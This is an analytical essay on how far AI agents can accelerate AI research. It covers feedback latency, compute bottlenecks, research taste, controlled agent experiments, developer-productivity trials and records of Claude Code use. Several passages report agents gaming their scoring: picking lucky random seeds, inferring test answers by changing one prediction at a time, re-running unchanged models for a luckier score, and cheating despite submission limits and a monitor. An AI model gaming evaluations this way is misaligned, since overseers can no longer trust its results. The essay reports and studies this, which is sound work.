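Deciding took one day of a ten-day cycle before the agents arrived and takes one day of a 4.8-day cycle afterwards. This seems manageable for one project, but becomes difficult when one person has to make the decisions for several.

Suppose a researcher supervises several of these faster cycles, each of which needs a day of her time. She can keep four going without delay. If she starts ten, she still makes only one decision a day, so each project gets a decision only every ten days. Her throughput, measured in completed experiments, is ten times what it was with her original single project, but her feedback latency is still ten days per cycle, as it was before she had any agents.

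Code review, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, forms the same kind of queue. The company expects that once AI writes code as well as its staff do, they will stop writing code and only review it. That would lengthen the queue unless the company also delegated the review to AI.

Delegating the decisions to an AI system would remove the wait for the researcher, and the ten-day cycle gives a rough idea of when that would be worthwhile. Suppose the AI could decide instantly but chose worse experiments than she does. In the original cycle, delegating saves one day in ten, so it is worthwhile only if the AI's choices produce at least 90% as much progress per cycle as hers. With the agents, the cycle falls from 4.8 days to 3.8, and the AI's choices need to be only 79% as good. If the team also cut the running time to 0.3 days, the requirement would fall to 52%. The requirement falls even though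 the researcher's judgement is no worse, because waiting for her decision takes up a larger share of the cycle as the other steps speed up.

This calculation counts only time. Poor choices also waste computing power, so a company that is short of it has more reason to keep its best people choosing experiments. The calculation also omits the value of having someone who understands why the research is heading where it is, which a company under pressure to move quickly could easily overlook too.

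### Faster research without an AI researcher

Many measures of progress towards automated research are based on how large a project an AI system can complete alone. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Paleka argues that this is the wrong guide to how quickly AI companies are speeding up, because AI can make researchers much faster by shortening their feedback loops, even if it remains poor at independent research.

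Taste is hard to train because it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good. The work of carrying out an idea is easier to teach. Paleka lists tasks such as turning instructions into code, working out what a researcher meant, launching experiments and fixing minor faults, checking for suspicious logic, spotting oddities in the data and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies have clear ways to score them. A company's researchers also do them at a keyboard, so it could train its models on records of what they type. Training models to do these tasks requires no new discovery in machine learning.

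In the ten-day cycle, most of these tasks are part of building and analysis, so they account for the speed-up of 2.1 and can't raise it above 2.5. A few could also shorten the run. If one of the three running days is typically lost to jobs that crash overnight or have to restart because of a bug, an agent that caught these faults at once would cut the cycle from 4.8 days to 3.8, a speed-up of 2.6, with a person still making every decision.

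So Paleka is right that an AI system that can't choose experiments could more than double the pace of research. The same system would score zero on a test that asked it to complete a whole project. Researchers who see twice as many results a year might also get better at choosing experiments, which the example leaves out.

But his title goes too far. Even if building and analysis took no time and the run never failed, the cycle would still take three days, two for the run and one waiting for a decision. The speed-up could not exceed 3.3 times unless the team learned more from each experiment. An AI system that was good at independent research could remove the day of waiting and choose experiments that taught the team more. AI may therefore be speeding up the work today even if it is bad at research, but that weakness limits how far the speed-up can go.

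### Computing power for experiments

If agents produce more experiments than a company has chips to run, jobs will queue and the running step will take longer. Five researchers at leading AI companies predicted this kind of shortage in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The shortage would be less serious if people, or AI systems doing their work, could need fewer chips by thinking more, for instance by designing smaller tests or stopping hopeless runs early.

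Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. It is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more computing power.

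Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two for the research it wanted to do. Over this period, compute became much cheaper while wages rose, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

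They then repeated the estimate, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because results from tiny models may be useless to a company building a huge one. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

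The disagreement depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, the relevant price is that of a unit of computing power, which fell relative to wages. Companies spent a larger share of their money on computing power as it got cheaper, as they would if it were replacing labour. But if research needs experiments near the size of the largest models, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose relative to wages because models grew so quickly. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

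These data aren't good enough to show which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and the figures for research compute are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected, but if it changed, both could be distorted. The second is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices in another way, the first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

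Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe these findings as inconclusive. They cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. They suggest that an easy way to improve the evidence is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

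When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (ε) is below 1, its exact value matters a great deal. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates how fast AI software could improve if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no additional chips. Using a standard economic formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, he finds that progress could become at most 2 to the power of ε/(1−ε) times as fast.

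| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law for a cycle that spends half its time on labour and half on running experiments. If the labour takes no time, the cycle is twice as fast. The law assumes that the team keeps running the same experiments in the same way. A higher elasticity means that the team changes its methods, using abundant labour to get more out of scarce chips.

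Estimates of this elasticity from other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between 2-fold and 100-fold. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible, with an elasticity of 0.83 to 1. The industrial estimates describe what happens when companies hire more workers, whereas AI systems doing research could also become smarter and think faster. More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments, and companies could favour the kinds of research that needed the fewest chips. On his figures, a shortage of compute would have little effect until labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

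Better algorithms would not help with experiments near the size of the largest models, because those models grow as well. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which labour can't replace large experiments at all. It doesn't rule out an intermediate case, because the number of AI researchers rose steeply in the same years and may have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

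The formula is open to doubt. A commenter on Davidson's post imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than normal. Using the same formula, with an elasticity typical of other industries, Bob could calculate that billions of superintelligent assistants would speed up his work only about fourfold, but today's researchers are much more than four times as fast as Bob. The limits in the table therefore hold only if companies now have a reasonable balance of labour and chips, and nobody has shown that they do.

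Some theories do not address the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the replacement of human labour by AI labour, but explicitly excludes cases in which a shortage of compute for experiments prevents an explosion.

### Slow corporations

Bob's situation resembles a longer thought experiment in Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares three imaginary companies that use the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour. The H100 in the table is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

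| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at a leading company that has hired quickly | The 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

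NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automating its research. Its 50 years represent one ordinary year in which AI researchers think 50 times faster than people.

SlowCorp has an enormous number of chips, but its small staff have only a week to decide what to do with them. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire progress in a tenth of its own year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp adds at least as much labour as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect it to speed up progress at least tenfold too, and their best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that a shortage of chips would limit AutomatedCorp to a small improvement has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at almost exactly the amount that companies have today.

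One possible explanation is that people need time to get started, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this makes SlowCorp look worse than it should. Another is that a few brilliant researchers are enough, in which case 200,000 of them would add less than expected. A third is that companies have hired people and bought chips until the two were in balance. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but it would gain very little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research has such a narrow point of balance, because the computing power available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and remained useful throughout.

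A critic in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out that computing power grew, but the number of experiments near the size of the largest models did not. One reply is that results from much smaller models should carry over to large ones. The critic doubts this, because models as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, can't reason well enough to show whether a method helps, so researchers experimenting on them might never have invented reasoning models. Another reply is that AutomatedCorp could deliberately build smaller models. If it aimed for about a thousandth of the training compute available to it, it would give up roughly four years of algorithmic progress but could run many more experiments at close to full size. The critic accepts that this is plausible.

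The tenfold and twentyfold figures are guesses, and the second depends on the first. The comparison is more useful for exposing an odd assumption than for predicting a speed-up. It works best for research in which small models give reliable answers. For abilities that appear only in large models, AutomatedCorp's extra staff might have many more ideas but be unable to test most of them.

### The length of a training run

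The thought experiment also ignores how long each experiment takes. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. The real company would have only one calendar year, so it would need to do the same work on 2.5 million chips in about five weeks. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference and assume the work divides well enough among the chips.

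To a researcher who thinks 50 times faster than a person, a three-day experiment feels like 150 days. If researchers like this took over the ten-day cycle, they would spend less than four hours in total on building, analysis and deciding, but the run would still take three days. The whole cycle would take 3.14 days, which is 3.2 times faster. To progress 20 times faster, they would also have to learn about six times as much from each cycle or shorten the run.

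Adding chips speeds up training only up to a point. A model learns in a long series of small adjustments, each of which starts from the result of the one before. A company can divide each adjustment among more chips, but the chips have to exchange results, and this communication takes up a growing share of the time. The company can also get results sooner by training smaller models or ending unpromising runs early, but those results are less reliable.

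If the run can't be shortened, companies would probably use abundant AI labour to run more variants at once and study each result more closely. The search example suggests this would help, but much less than extra rounds would. The delay between generations of models has the same cause on a larger scale, since a final training run is the only experiment that companies can't replace with a smaller one.

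### How research taste enters the models

Researchers can still make progress under all three limits by making better choices. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group behind *AI 2027*, captures this by separating coding from research taste. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster. Taste includes both how well researchers choose what to do and how much they learn from the results.

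In the model, research effort equals research taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company completes. That number depends on coding labour and computing power, which are mild complements in the model. As coding gets faster, the company runs short of chips, and further improvements in coding matter less. Better taste avoids this limit because it raises the value of every experiment. A researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste in the model, so a company staffed entirely by such people would make 3.7 times as much progress with the same number of experiments.

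The search example shows how much taste can matter. A team with better taste would pick its trials from a better set of ideas. If the average trial gained one standard deviation instead of nothing, ten rounds of 10 trials would gain 25.4 standard deviations instead of 15.4. Doubling the trials in each round, with no improvement in taste, would raise the total only to 18.7.

The AI Futures Project describes an extreme case called a taste-only singularity, in which better taste keeps progress accelerating even without more chips or faster coding. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Burtsev's ratio depends on the same balance between feedback and growing difficulty, but here all the feedback comes from choosing and interpreting experiments better. A company that wanted the fastest possible progress would therefore have the strongest reason to hand AI the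 decisions that set the direction of research, which are also the ones where people still have the clearest advantage.

The numbers for taste are weak evidence. AI Futures Project says only some of the model's values have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. The model's estimate for the full automation of coding is three to five years later than the one in *AI 2027*, mainly because it represents automated research differently. The scale for taste also has to extend far beyond any human researcher. If an AI system were three times as far above the median as the best people in the model, the same rule would give it about 50 times the median researcher's taste, and nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist.

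Treating taste and experiments as separate quantities may also overstate how much taste can grow without new experiments. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and some of that knowledge goes out of date as models change. If AI systems acquire taste in the same way, they will need a steady supply of new results, and producing each result takes chips and running time.

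## Controlled tests: set problems, choice of next step, and speed of work

Researchers have partly measured how well AI agents choose and carry out experiments by letting them decide different amounts of a research project and comparing the results with what people achieve. The tests range from those where people set the goal, the measure of success and the starting code to those where an agent gets a question and a budget. Agents now do extremely well when people make nearly all the decisions in advance, but badly when left to make nearly all of them themselves.

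### Making training code faster

In one of its standard tests, Anthropic has a Claude model speed up the code that trains a small model. The rewritten code must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

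The size of a speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold speed-up here doesn't mean that Anthropic could train its real models 52 times faster. Suppose the best possible version of a program runs in one minute. An agent that finds this version gets a 52-fold speed-up if the original took 52 minutes, but only a 4-fold speed-up if an engineer had already cut the time to four minutes. Anthropic gives the same warning and puts more weight on the comparison between models, which all start from the same code.

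The gains are far smaller when the code is already good. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise.

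METR estimates that the volunteers put about 16 hours of work into each 1% gain, at a cost of roughly $2,500. Much of that time went into ideas that failed. METR calls this estimate very uncertain, but if it is right, even the best agent was better value than a person only for budgets up to $3,300. Anthropic and METR used different programs and mostly different models, so differences in starting code may not explain the whole gap between 52-fold and 1.5%. But the speedrun is probably closer to the situation at a company whose engineers have already found the easy savings.

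### Searching for a method with a fixed score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues left more to the agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic project in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents designed the experiments. The agents worked on a small-scale version of the problem people face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from these labels to do the task better than the weak model.

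The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best result − teacher's result)

The best result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best result is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five further days, using 800 hours of agent time in total. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

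The agents had several advantages over the researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. They trained copies of a model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. They also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score changed. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and they acknowledge that unlimited scoring let the agents use the final test as practice material.

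Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied the agents' best method to two other datasets, changing only its settings. Anthropic, quoted in Import AI (2026), reports a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematical answers and 0.47 for checking computer code, which is still double the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods worked for mathematics but failed for code.

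Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system that Anthropic uses for its products. The method added half a point, which is within noise. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the method, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the experiment, wasn't the agents' best, and Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it badly. Nobody has shown whether the best method works at full scale.

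A later project had better safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

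1. Read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. Choose a training method and describe it in a short paper, before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to an automated monitor, which rejects banned shortcuts.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result for the other agents.

The agents never saw the test questions. Their score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers kept one more benchmark completely hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the original model on it for all ten faults. Improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

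For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people had one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. That gives the agents an advantage even if their ideas are no better. If 150 methods were equally good and differed in score only because of measurement noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct, for much the same reasons. The result does show the value of fast feedback, because a team that can test 150 ideas in two days can still succeed when many of them are bad.

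The safeguards seem to have worked fairly well. The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually, the agent had re-run an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt, but they caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also ran an early test on a model close to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best set raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score covers only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the audit that produced it, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 may be further apart in other respects.

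### Whether human direction helped

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team received a different, loosely worded research direction, while those in the other received none. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. They ran 30 searches that began with a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose where to begin, and both groups did about equally well. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

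One likely reason is that the two projects gave different kinds of help. Loose directions kept Wen's agents working on different things but let them work out the details. Chen's agents had to start by faithfully implementing one specific method. In Wen and colleagues' preliminary tests, agents given specific ideas also did much worse than agents given loose directions, although Claude had written the specific ideas. Chen's agents also ran on a newer model and started with a literature survey, which may have supplied much of what a human adviser would have told them.

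In both projects, people chose the problem and the score. Chen's result suggests that agents can choose their own methods when a good score is available, which is much less than directing a research programme. Letting agents choose their methods also makes the choice of score more important, because they will pursue whatever it rewards. When Chen's agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

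Many research problems have no good score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that these include important parts of alignment research. Agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company could wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Success on problems with a reliable score can't rule this out, because on those problems the score would reveal the errors.

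### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions of this kind. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper, which one or more members of the original team then reviewed. The agent couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

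One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for chips. The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

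The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and nine had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the original teams' early approaches.

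When early experiments gave disappointing results, the agents abandoned ambitious ideas without a proper trial, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The tables agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the argument "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

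A reviewing program read both agents' drafts as they worked. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both had enough time and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Slow feedback wasn't the problem for these agents, because they got criticism quickly but used it to revise the paper when they needed to reconsider the project.

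A repeat of the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex software, had similar results. This agent did find a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible bias. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

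METR has since found a similar weakness using different tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to its tests of AI models. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation includes deciding what to measure, and in both of Anthropic's projects people had already decided that for the agents.

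How much this weakness slows an AI company depends on the kind of research it does. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas come years apart. If so, agents that need a clear goal could still do most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended questions.

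### Choosing the next step

Researchers often have to decide what to try next, which involves more than following a plan but less than running a whole project. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions, using records of its staff working with Claude between January and March 2026 on problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

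The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Testing a model only at moments when people chose badly makes it look better than it is. Suppose a model and a researcher each pick a good step 70% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and the judge picks at random when both steps are good or both are bad. When the researcher has chosen badly, the model wins the 70% of cases where it chooses well and half of the other 30%, for a total of 85%. When the researcher has chosen well, the model wins only half of the 70% of cases where it also chooses well, or 35%.

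| | Researcher chose badly | Researcher chose well | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled model (invented example) | 85% | 35% | 50% |
| Claude models in Anthropic's test | 64% for Mythos Preview | About 20% | Unknown |

The example shows why a score above 50% on the 129 moments is not evidence that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. It doesn't prove that Claude's judgement is worse, because situations that mislead a person may mislead a model too, which would lower the 85%. If the 64% and 20% held for all decisions, Claude would do better overall only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and treats the researcher's choice as a fixed reference point for comparing models.

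The judge also had information about how the researcher's steps turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestions. This favoured the model when the researcher had taken a detour that failed, though the model's suggestion could have failed as well. On the other 127 moments, it favoured the researcher, whose step had worked. Some of the gap between 64% and 20% may therefore come from this hindsight and not from the quality of the suggestions.

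The judge, Claude, may also be biased towards suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result suggests that it doesn't favour Claude every time, but a milder bias could still be present in both sets. A newer model might gain from that bias if its suggestions were more like the judge's. Anthropic could check this by asking researchers to judge the same pairs without knowing which suggestion came from a person.

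The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. But with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Carrying out both suggestions and comparing the results would be the most convincing test, but it would take time and chips for every decision.

### How much faster people work with AI

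An AI system doesn't need good judgement to save a researcher time. In 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. This is one reason to be careful with AI company employees' estimates of their own productivity.

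The tools in that trial are now well out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and explains why METR no longer trusted the method. A negative number in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

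| Data | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved any time. But METR (2026) thinks the results probably understate AI's benefits. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

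A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks where AI helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. AI would save 25 of the 100 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial covers six tasks and the measured saving is five of 60 hours, or about 8%.

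The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended tasks were also harder to fit into the study, though AI might have saved more time on them.

Agents made time harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while they waited. A task might take three hours from start to finish but need only twenty minutes of the developer's attention. Some developers also said that the quality of their work, such as how much testing or documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI, so tasks that took the same time might not have been done equally well. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak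 evidence of how much.

METR considered shorter, better-paid trials, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Another option was to give everyone the same task, so that nobody could choose which tasks to submit. METR tried a version of this in November 2026, randomly assigning people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

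Everyone had an AI system, so nobody had a reason to avoid the trial for fear of working without one. But this means the 1.8 figure measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not how much either helps compared with no AI. METR describes the trial as a pilot, and its notes get less review than its research posts. The task also had a fixed goal and a clear measure, and agents do best under those conditions.

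The trial counted only active human time, so its result doesn't measure how much faster the whole research cycle would be. In the earlier ten-day example, building, analysis and deciding take seven days, and the experiment runs for three. Making all the human work 1.8 times faster would cut the cycle to 6.9 days, so the team would complete only about 1.45 times as many cycles.

### Experiments on feedback latency

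None of these experiments varied feedback latency alone. Wen and colleagues came close when they limited how often agents could submit predictions for scoring, but this changed how much feedback the agents got rather than how long they waited for it. The limit was meant to prevent cheating, and it worked only when set to around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway.

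Another of their preliminary tests shows how agents can shorten the wait themselves. Agents that had to plan, code, test and run full training in a fixed order did worse than agents that could organise their own work. The second group often ran a quick, small experiment first and did a full training run only if the idea still looked promising.

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra day, which extended the deadline without shortening the feedback delay. They doubt several more weeks would have helped much, because the agents had already settled on weak approaches and left resources unused.

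Comparing the projects doesn't isolate the effect of delay either. Agents succeeded in Chen's project, where a training run took half an hour, and in Wen's, where it took less than two hours. But both projects also had a fixed score, so the agents might have succeeded more because the feedback was clear than because it was fast. The failures on the NeurIPS questions don't separate these two effects, since those agents got quick reviews but had no reliable score to improve.

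Arithmetic suggests that a longer delay would have hurt Chen's agents badly. If training had taken a day instead of 30 minutes, five agents could have tested at most ten methods in 48 hours, rather than 150. Under the assumptions of the earlier search example, the best of ten independent ideas is about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, compared with about 2.6 for the best of 150. The loss would probably be greater in practice, because the agents also learned from one another's results between attempts.

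Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem for safety research. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers might need many runs of that length to observe it reliably. Work on preventing that behaviour could progress more slowly than work on capabilities that a computer can score in minutes. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers can reserve long runs for the most promising ideas.

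Both teams have published their code, so other researchers could test the effect of delay directly. They could run identical groups of agents on the same fault, giving one group each result immediately, another after six hours and a third after a day. If every group had the same total time, the difference in their final scores would show how much the delay reduces progress. If every group had the same number of attempts instead, the difference would show whether agents that have to wait choose their next attempt any better.

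## Work records: who makes which decisions

Records of ordinary work show which decisions people leave to agents when those people have a job to finish, whereas controlled tests measure what agents can do under conditions researchers have chosen. Some of the most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After a user types a request, Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands, and then the user replies.

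### Planning and execution in a single session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each transcript, listed every meaningful decision and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

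In the document-order test, a researcher might ask Claude to train a small model with the best documents last, compare it with the usual order and stop after three runs of each. She has made the planning decisions about the question, the comparison and the stopping point. Claude decides how to sort the files and which command starts the runs. If she forgets to say which score decides the winner, Claude has to pick one, which is also a planning decision because it settles what counts as success. Some of the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made may be choices like this, which users never meant to delegate.

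Claude did more between prompts when it made more of the decisions. The average prompt led to about ten actions, and some led to more than a hundred. Prompts led to an average of about eight actions in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Anthropic defined one group by execution and the other by planning, so the doubling doesn't isolate the effect of who plans. Longer jobs also leave more decisions to Claude, whatever the user intends.

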